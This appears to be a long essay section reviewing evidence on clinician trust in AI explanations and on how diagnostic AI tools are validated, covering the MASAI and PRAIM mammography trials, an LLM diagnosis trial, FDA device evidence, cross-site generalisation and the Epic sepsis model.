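Some clinicians want reasons only when the tool's output surprises them. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a prototype that displayed the risk of a patient's treatment failing to control the virus, along with the factors LIME had identified. One participant said they would open the explanation "if my feeling does not agree with the AI generator", but probably not otherwise.

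Reading the tool's reasons only when it disagrees with the clinician is a sensible way to save time, but nobody will look at them if both make the same mistake. When they disagree, she will read an argument against her own view, which may persuade her even if she was right. The participant was also predicting their own behaviour. The model was not running during the sessions and the risk levels on screen were illustrations, so participants had no real predictions to disagree with.

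Others at the clinic wanted reasons because these might help them find something to fix. One said that if homelessness made up part of a patient's risk, a social worker could look for housing. LIME's factors describe the model, not the causes of treatment failure, so acting on them could go wrong in the way Carriero and colleagues warn about. But here the staff had their own grounds for thinking housing mattered, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to receive medication.

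Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues studied what happens when two explanations conflict in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, every clinician saw three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, while the second method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

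The conflicts did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then find out what was wrong with the patient. A senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion.

Rahman and colleagues chose cases in which the alert was correct to find out whether a poor explanation would make clinicians dismiss a good prediction. The interviews therefore do not show how the clinicians would have treated conflicting explanations of a false alarm. At the bedside, a nurse does not yet know whether the alert is correct, only how often such alerts have been right before, so her tolerance of bad explanations depends on a good track record.

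Nine of the 14 clinicians mentioned evidence or clinical usefulness when discussing trust. One doctor said they would have to trust a system "more quickly" if someone showed that it always outperformed the clinicians in a similar hospital. But 12 of the 14 also said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. Clinicians would easily trust a tool that always agreed with them, but it would be of little use because it would never correct them.

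Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians become familiar with it. This is plausible, but the researchers interviewed each of the 14 clinicians once, and none had worked with AI-driven decision support. The conclusion therefore rests on how the clinicians expected their trust to develop.

### What developers and clinicians mean by validation

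Clinicians and developers do not always have the same evidence in mind when they talk about validation. Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, questioned 49 people working on five European research projects:

| | Technical group (30) | Clinical group (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable models make AI trustworthy | 66.7% | 84.2% |
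| Transparent, traceable data and models make AI trustworthy | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Usually test on new external data when possible | 86.7% | 52.6% |
| Never perform external validation | not given | 36.8% |

The clinical group favoured explainability more than the technical group did, but did less testing of whether a model works elsewhere. With small datasets, the technical group most often chose to split the data several ways and test on each part in turn. The clinical group most often chose to split it once, which makes the result depend more on which patients fall into the test set.

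These differences are based on small numbers, since 36.8% of the clinical group is seven people. Some in the clinical group may have left external validation to technical colleagues. All 49 people were involved in AI research, so ordinary hospital doctors might be even further from the developers' view.

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. A radiologist who reads that a tool has a sensitivity of 90% still has to work out what that means for the film in front of her. If she then asks for an explanation, a better-written validation report may give her the help she is looking for.

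### What changes stated trust

In a vignette study, researchers vary the description of a tool and see how people's ratings change. Unlike a survey such as the one at Emory, this can show how much an explanation would raise trust compared with good test results. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals each rated 16 scenarios that varied in eight features. Three were "outcome signals", including the tool's stated accuracy, and five were "process signals", including whether the tool gave an explanation and whether the team agreed about it.

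Because everyone rated all the scenarios, a statistical model could separate the effect of each feature from how trusting a person was in general. The effect on trust was 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for team consensus and 0.63 for explainability, but only 0.10 for stated accuracy. If these effects carried over to practice, a familiar interface would raise the radiologist's trust more than high stated accuracy would.

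The size of a feature's effect depends on how much the feature varies between scenarios. Accuracy would probably matter more if the descriptions contrasted 60% with 95% than if they contrasted 88% with 92%. Ríos-Díaz also reports that process signals made up 80.3% of the total effect, but there were five of them and only three outcome signals. If all eight had equal effects, process signals would still have made up 62.5%. The total effect of process signals was about four times that of outcome signals, but the average effect per signal was about two and a half times as large.

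Rating a scenario is also very different from using a tool. A scenario can mention an explanation without showing it to the rater, while in practice the explanation may be confusing or wrong. The scenario states the tool's accuracy, whereas a radiologist at work sees the software succeed and fail on her own patients. Raters don't have to act on bad advice or deal with the consequences, so their ratings measure how trustworthy each description sounds.

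Clinicians may have good reason to give team consensus a lot of weight. Colleagues who have used a tool for a year know something about its errors, and Durán and Jongsma count expert approval as evidence of reliability. But if those colleagues trust the tool only because others do, their agreement is not further evidence that it is reliable.

Performance mattered much more in an experiment with patients. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a December 2024 survey of 3,000 American adults. Each person considered 12 imaginary medical visits in pairs and chose one from each pair. Describing the AI as at least as good as specialists raised the chance that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5%. The presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4%. People also preferred AI that had official approval or certification, and AI trained on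 representative data.

These findings do not establish that patients care about accuracy and clinicians do not. "Better than a specialist" is easier to interpret than an accuracy figure, and choosing between two visits requires a comparison that rating one scenario at a time does not. The features the university lists also do not include an explanation of the diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether patients would put performance ahead of reasons. It does show that many people would accept evidence they could not check themselves, much as Babic and colleagues say doctors do with drugs.

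A general accuracy figure may have little effect because it helps so little with the case at hand. In an experiment in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but describing its performance on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Wang draws lessons for physicians but does not describe the participants as physicians, so the result needs repeating with clinicians. For the radiologist, the equivalent would be the software's error rate on films like this one, which is still validation but in a form she can use.

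### Trust as a measure of success

Researchers often treat higher trust as a success in itself. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a development team that expected to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. After trying a tool with clinicians, the team decided that a richer display, the "5-second prediction graph", created trust most effectively. One person in the study defined explainability as "how much clinicians trust the output of the AI", not how transparent the algorithm is. By that definition, a misleading display would count as a good explanation if clinicians believed it.

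*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics gave a tool called AICare an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. They built this trust through checks such as clicking on a point in time to see the patient's measurements, which seems a good habit. But the paper also presents it as a benefit that clinicians could "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". This is harmless if it means that a doctor who has checked the measurements can be confident in her own decision, but dangerous if it means that her confidence in the tool no longer depends on how often the tool is right.

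Even measures with "behaviour" in their name may record only opinions. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured "behavioral trust" by asking physicians whether they would adopt a recommendation without extensively checking the literature. The experiments in which doctors kept or changed a diagnosis are better evidence of reliance, because they recorded what doctors did rather than what they said they would do.

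### Feeling informed and being informed

Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand a tool. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues studied 27 clinicians: ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. They learned some basic ideas about AI, then assessed outputs from software that checks retinal scans for eye damage caused by cancer drugs. Ud Din and colleagues, who describe all 27 as ophthalmologists, report that comprehension varied significantly across six types of output and that the clinicians often overestimated how much they had understood.

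Twenty-seven people are too few to show how large the problem is among clinicians generally, and the oncologists may have been less used to reading such scans. But the finding casts doubt on studies that measure understanding by asking people to rate it. In another study in the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM as highly understandable. A clinician who wrongly believed the coloured patch outlined the pneumonia might have rated it highly too.

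A survey of doctors in Saudi Arabia, *The application of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening*, found a similar mismatch. Of the respondents, 55% reported good knowledge of AI-based screening for diabetic eye disease, but 63% agreed that AI and telemedicine could be used interchangeably. Even if the other 45% all agreed, at least 18% of respondents both reported good knowledge and agreed, which is about a third of those who reported good knowledge. Some may have meant only that a clinic could screen patients by either method, which would be a smaller mistake.

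Wang's participants showed the opposite pattern. Those who saw the AI's record on similar cases made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. So a hospital that chose a display by asking staff which one helped them understand the tool could reject the one that most improved their decisions.

### What preferences can decide

Clinicians' preferences are good evidence about whether they will use a tool, and some of its faults can be pointed out only by users. The HIV prototype numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, so staff could not tell when the measurements had been taken. At Emory, the clinicians gave their highest average rating to a tool not disrupting their work. If people close an alert without reading it, neither a faithful explanation nor an excellent trial will help.

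A clinician's wish for reasons also has some moral weight, because she has to answer for the diagnosis. A hospital might therefore reasonably provide reasons even if they did not improve accuracy, as long as they did not make her more likely to accept wrong advice. Experiments need to test for that effect, because a clinician can sincerely like an explanation that misleads her. Stated accuracy had a small effect in the Spanish study, but accuracy is no less important to a patient whose pneumonia the software misses.

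To find out which form of transparency serves clinicians better, researchers could randomly assign them to see either the reasons for an output or the tool's record on similar patients. They would include some wrong advice, test what the clinicians understood and compare their decisions. Wang's experiment comes closest, because it compared displays by the decisions people made with them. But all five displays described performance rather than giving reasons for the output.

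## How diagnostic tools are tested, and what trials have found

A claim that a tool finds 90% of pneumonias may come from a test on stored films or from a trial with thousands of patients. A radiologist who relies on a tool's track record needs to know which, because good results on stored films do not guarantee that patients benefit.

### From stored films to real patients

Developers usually begin by setting aside some of their films, training the model on the rest and testing it on the held-out films. A good result means that the model has done more than memorise its training films. But the held-out films come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training films, so the test can miss a shortcut.

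Tests on stored mammograms, including those from external datasets, cannot always show whether the software was right. Suppose it flags an old mammogram that two radiologists cleared. Nobody called the woman back, so nobody knows whether a biopsy would have found cancer, and the researchers may count a correct flag as a false alarm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives this uncertainty as a reason for studying screening as it happens.

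A hospital can next run the software silently, so that it analyses each new film and stores the result but no clinician sees it. The hospital learns whether the software works with its equipment, how accurate it is on current patients and how many alerts it would raise in a day. But nobody acts on the alerts, so the true diagnosis behind some of them remains unknown. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, also point out that a tool's accuracy alone does not show what will happen when a person uses it.

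Reader studies address that question, and most of the experiments on explanations were of this kind. They can show whether the tool changes clinicians' judgments of set cases, but not whether the same clinicians would behave that way with a full waiting room and real consequences. The design can also make the tool look better than it is. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone, then again that day with a language model's suggestions. As with the neurosurgeons who always saw the heat map last, any improvement could have come partly from a second look. A second group that reconsidered the cases without the model would have shown how much.

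In a prospective accuracy study, researchers use the tool on patients as they arrive and follow up what it finds. If the software flags a mammogram that the radiologists cleared, the hospital can call the woman back and check whether she has cancer. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The comparison used the same women, so differences between patients cannot explain this result. But all the women had three readings, so the study could not show how many cancers would have been found later if the AI had replaced one radiologist.

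In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to care with or without the diagnostic tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare what happens to them. A good trial establishes that introducing the tool caused a change in that setting, but doesn't by itself show which part of the tool was responsible or whether a later version will do as well. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials.

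### The Swedish mammography trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. This takes a lot of work, since the vast majority of women screened are healthy, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. After each examination, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it either to two radiologists without AI or to a procedure using Transpara, a commercial deep learning program (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). In that procedure, Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and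 two read those scored 10. The radiologists always saw the score. If it was 8 or more, they read the images first without help and then with marks on the suspicious areas. They made the final decision about whether to call the woman back.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Screening has either missed these cancers or come too early to catch them, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. The counts of cancers found and mammograms read come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*,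 and the counts of interval cancers follow from the published rates:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

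### How a non-inferiority trial works

Most trials ask whether a new method is better than the old one. MASAI's researchers mainly wanted to know whether the new method was acceptable, because it saved so much work that a hospital might adopt it even if it was only as good. They therefore designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. They set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The calculation uses

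ratio = interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate without AI

and the AI procedure passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies below 1.20. The conclusion depends on the width of the interval as well as on the ratio, as two imaginary trials with the same ratio show:

| Trial | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, but no proof of fewer interval cancers |
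| Imaginary smaller trial | 0.88 | 0.60 to 1.29 | No proof of non-inferiority |
| Imaginary larger trial | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.98 | Non-inferior, with fewer interval cancers |

MASAI passed narrowly, and its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the AI procedure had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about four times in ten. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nevertheless reported "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

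The choice of margin is a value judgment. At the rate in the control group, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 extra cases for every 100,000 women screened. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload, and someone who cared less about radiologists' time might have wanted a stricter margin.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Researchers cannot count cancers that nobody has found, so they calculate

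sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 338 out of 420 cancers with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Two random groups of almost the same size should have started with similar numbers of cancers, yet 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Chance may account for some of the difference. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening, or later, or for the rest of the woman's life. Finding any of these cancers raises the sensitivity, even if it would never have harmed her.

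Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers were clinically important. Most were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue (68 against 45), but no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Among interval cancers, the AI group had fewer large tumours (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively. The trial has not shown that using AI reduces deaths.

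### What the trial tells a radiologist about one mammogram

Lång and colleagues also counted the cancers found at each level of risk in the AI group, among the first 80,000 women in the trial:

| Transpara score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist in a programme like the Swedish one knows that about one in 14 women whose mammograms scored 10 turned out to have cancer. She also knows that a hospital can leave mammograms with lower scores to a single experienced reader without a large rise in interval cancers. She could not learn either fact from a heat map, even one that was perfectly faithful to the model.

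The radiologist cannot tell from the figures whether this woman is the one in 14 or one of the other 13, so she still has to look at the images. The software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. They had to judge the images to make those decisions, and a mark in the right place may have helped. The trial cannot show whether the marks helped, because it introduced the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together in the AI group.

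The table includes only cancers that radiologists found, and in earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, more than half of interval cancers had scores below 10. The true risk at a score of 1 to 7 is therefore probably higher than one in 5,000.

Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists. Radiologists who know that a low score rarely means cancer should raise fewer false alarms, and they should miss fewer cancers when they see a score of 10. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the scores do not seem to have led radiologists to recall many more healthy women. But the researchers warn that over-reliance could grow once hospitals regard the software as safe.

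The results come from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all experienced. The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. That would show how a new version scores the images, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

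### The German study without random assignment

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large as MASAI and much more varied. It covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 German screening sites and five makes of mammography machine. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each case whether to use AI-supported viewing software from the company Vara.

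The software tagged more than half of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alerted radiologists if they judged the examination to be normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and required them to confirm or change their decision. Radiologists therefore made an initial decision before seeing the AI's warning, as some researchers recommend for reducing over-reliance.

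The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, because the way some radiologists used the software biased the comparison. They saw the "normal" tags in their worklist, read those cases quickly in the AI viewer, and switched to their usual software for the rest. The group without AI therefore contained more of the suspicious mammograms.

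Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment.

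The adjustment is reasonable, and the direction of the original bias is clear. Eisemann and colleagues also applied their method to a placebo comparison, where AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check doesn't rule out a moderate bias. MASAI needed no such adjustment, because radiologists could not choose which women's mammograms went into the AI group.

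The safety net alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were for cancers. The study had no results on interval cancers when it was published, and the company updated the AI models three times during the study. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can work in ordinary screening with many radiologists, but weaker evidence than MASAI about how much of the improvement the AI caused.

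### Certified software that did not improve diagnosis

Prof. Valmed is a language model system that doctors can use for diagnosis. In March 2025 it received a CE mark, which allows it to be sold in the European Union for medical use. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial called ALLIANCE, published as a preprint in 2026. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease. About a quarter of them were rheumatology specialists.

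Doctors with the software named the correct disease as their first choice 33.3% of the time, and doctors without it 35.0%. Those without it were still encouraged to use any resources except language models, according to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces. Before either group had help, they scored 22.2% and 23.3% respectively, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Both groups improved by about the same amount, but doctors with the software took 94 seconds per case and the others took 206.

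The software's first choice was right only 33.3% of the time, so doctors who copied it every time would have done no better. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a more accurate system could do. With three cases, the result also depends heavily on which diseases the researchers picked. When they counted a case as correct if any of a doctor's three suggestions was right, the software group scored 49.2% and the control group 39.2%. Even that gap was not statistically significant, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

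The average confidence of doctors using the software rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they were more overconfident at the end than at the start. The software may not have been the cause, because the control group was also overconfident and the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues got a better result in another randomised trial in rheumatology, this time with medical students. Students who used a language model were significantly more accurate than those who used conventional resources, and also did better than the model alone. They spent 505 seconds per case, against 287 for the students with conventional resources, perhaps because they were checking the model's suggestions. But students had more to gain than qualified doctors, and the trials differ too much to tell whether the extra time mattered.

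Evidence from real patients is harder to find. Syfrah also lists a study of hospital patients with newly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, whose doctors receive a report by several language models on possible complications. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have diagnosed equally well without the reports. *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial* (2025), a registered trial, is designed to test whether a GPT-5-class model helps doctors diagnose kidney disease. For now, doctors who want to know whether a language model will improve their patients' diagnoses have to rely mainly on experiments with written cases.

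### How the effect can change with use

A trial may also measure an effect that does not last. Clinicians may come to trust a tool too much, start to ignore its alerts, or learn when it tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with algorithms, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a trial could measure. Imagine that radiologists find the following numbers of cancers out of 100:

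| Situation | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| They have never used the tool | 74 |
| They use it for the first time | 82 |
| They have used it for a year and still have it | 78 |
| They have used it for a year and it is switched off | 70 |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 detected cancers, from 74 to 82. The habituation effect is a loss of 4, from 82 to 78, as the radiologists get used to the tool. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 4, which is what a hospital gets if it uses the tool permanently. The skilling effect compares radiologists who have lost the tool with those who never had it. It is a loss of 4, from 74 to 70, because those who lost the tool have become worse at reading without help.

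MASAI was not designed to separate these effects. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so the same people read for both. If working with the AI made them less careful without it, the control group would have done worse than usual and the AI would have looked better than it was. If the AI's marks taught them to spot subtle cancers, the bias would have gone the other way. Randomly assigning radiologists to work with or without the AI for the whole trial would have avoided this, but with only 16 radiologists, differences in skill between the groups could easily have affected the result.

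### How many cleared tools have been through a trial

By 5 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found registered trials for only 34 of them (2.5%). Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

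The researchers made the links in three steps. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's online summaries of the devices, then searched PubMed for papers that mentioned those numbers.

This method can miss a trial if the FDA's summary does not give its number, as may happen when researchers run the trial after clearance or in another country. It seems to have missed MASAI, although Abulibdeh and colleagues cite that trial's early results in their introduction. MASAI took place only in Sweden, and none of the 34 trials took place in a single country outside the United States, although the location of one was unknown. MASAI is on the same trial registry and tested Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer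 screening* describes as FDA-approved. Including it would have raised the 34 to 35. It would also have raised the three to four if an interval cancer counts as a patient outcome rather than a measure of accuracy.

The method also missed some FDA summaries that were not available in full, as well as unregistered studies and makers' unpublished tests. The 34 trials it did find included four retrospective ones, although the paper's abstract calls all 34 prospective.

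Other counts give somewhat different figures, but none found that trials were common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found reports of a randomised trial for six. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* examined what makers had reported about their own testing and found a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of devices, an analysis of existing data for 68.6% and no clinical testing for 22.8%.

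Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of ten trials with patient outcomes, only about 2% of cleared devices would have such a trial. Some devices may not need one. Software that measures the angle of a bone, for example, can be useful if it measures accurately, and the researchers did not sort the devices by risk or autonomy. But for tools that influence a diagnosis, the shortage of trials seriously weakens the case for relying on tested performance. London and Ghassemi compared AI with drugs that doctors trust because of randomised trials, but most cleared tools have no public evidence of that kind.

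### What researchers are asked to disclose

Reporting standards are checklists of what a published study should contain. Three of them cover different stages of testing:

| Standard | Type of study | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | The tool's intended use and place in the workflow, where the data came from, how the researchers tested the tool, and possible bias between groups of patients |
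| DECIDE-AI | Early use in real care | Who used the tool and how they learned to use it, how often they followed its advice, errors and harms, and changes to the software during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | The software version, how the researchers chose inputs and handled poor or missing ones, how the output entered into decisions, and an analysis of errors |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an older standard for diagnostic tests because AI raises questions that seldom arise with a blood test, such as whether the tool's maker developed it with data from some of the patients in the study.

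Details like these can change how a radiologist reads a result. MASAI's researchers reported that Transpara gave no score for 306 of the first 39,996 examinations in the AI group, and that radiologists read those in the standard way. If the researchers had not said how those examinations were read, she could not tell whether the results include the software's failures. PRAIM's researchers reported that the software was updated during the study, so she knows that the detection rate comes from a series of versions, not from the one her hospital might buy.

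The checklists work only if researchers and journals use them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that STARD-AI's length could discourage people from using it and that new kinds of AI may soon make it outdated. A study can also meet every item and still be weak, for example because it included only three cases, but reporting that number lets readers decide how much weight to give the result.

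## Whether tested performance carries over to another hospital and patient

Suppose two hospitals install a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. At the first, 20% of the patients tested have the disease. At the second, where doctors use the tool to screen people with few symptoms, only 1% do. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | 20% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
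| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

The tool is equally good at both hospitals, but at the second, 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

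where prevalence is the share of tested patients who are ill. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can work out from a published study how far to believe a flag. An explanation would not help with this, because a given film would produce the same heat map at both hospitals.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% when the tool moves, and often they don't.

### Different patients and different machines

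*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six models tested both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. All six did worse on data from elsewhere. The overall losses were slight, but specificity often fell the most, which means more false alarms. One model, trained to recognise fractures on younger patients' films, had a sharp drop in specificity on older patients.

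The imaging device also affects how well an AI program performs. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from three devices at six Swiss screening sites, and compared a single cut-off for all devices with a separate one for each. The data included only 130 cancers, about 43 per device, so the best cut-off for any one device is uncertain.

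Even machines of the same make may produce different images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* found varied settings and several versions of one manufacturer's software in use at the same time. An update to the imaging software can also affect the performance of a diagnostic tool that has not itself changed. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a study of ultrasound scans of breast masses, some models performed as well after an update and others did not.

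Even a large test on stored images does not establish that software will perform as well at another hospital. Researchers tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. It found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. They then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the new data differed enough that the software's cut-off needed resetting.

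Resetting the cut-off works only for some kinds of change. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount, the patients' ranking stays the same, and raising the cut-off by that amount restores the old performance. If the scanner makes some healthy patients score higher than patients with cancer, no cut-off can fully separate the two groups. AUROC measures how well the scores rank patients, as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

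### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software used by more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The comparison with Epic's own figures comes from the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*:

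| | Epic's test | Michigan's test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Who counted as having sepsis | Patients billed for sepsis | Patients who met federal surveillance criteria, or had a diagnosis code together with clinical signs |
| When sepsis began | When a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics | When the patient met the criteria |

The model raised an alert in 6,971 of the stays, but missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had it. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

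Moving to another hospital does not fully explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that he considered imprecise. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of the model silently during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC for the same predictions was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

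The first version also had a fault similar to a shortcut. It used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Epic's test could easily miss this because it dated sepsis from when a clinician acted. A doctor who saw "antibiotics" at the top of a list of reasons might have noticed the fault immediately. Such a list would have been easy to produce, because the model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as NEWS adds up points. The main reason outsiders could not read the model was that it was proprietary.

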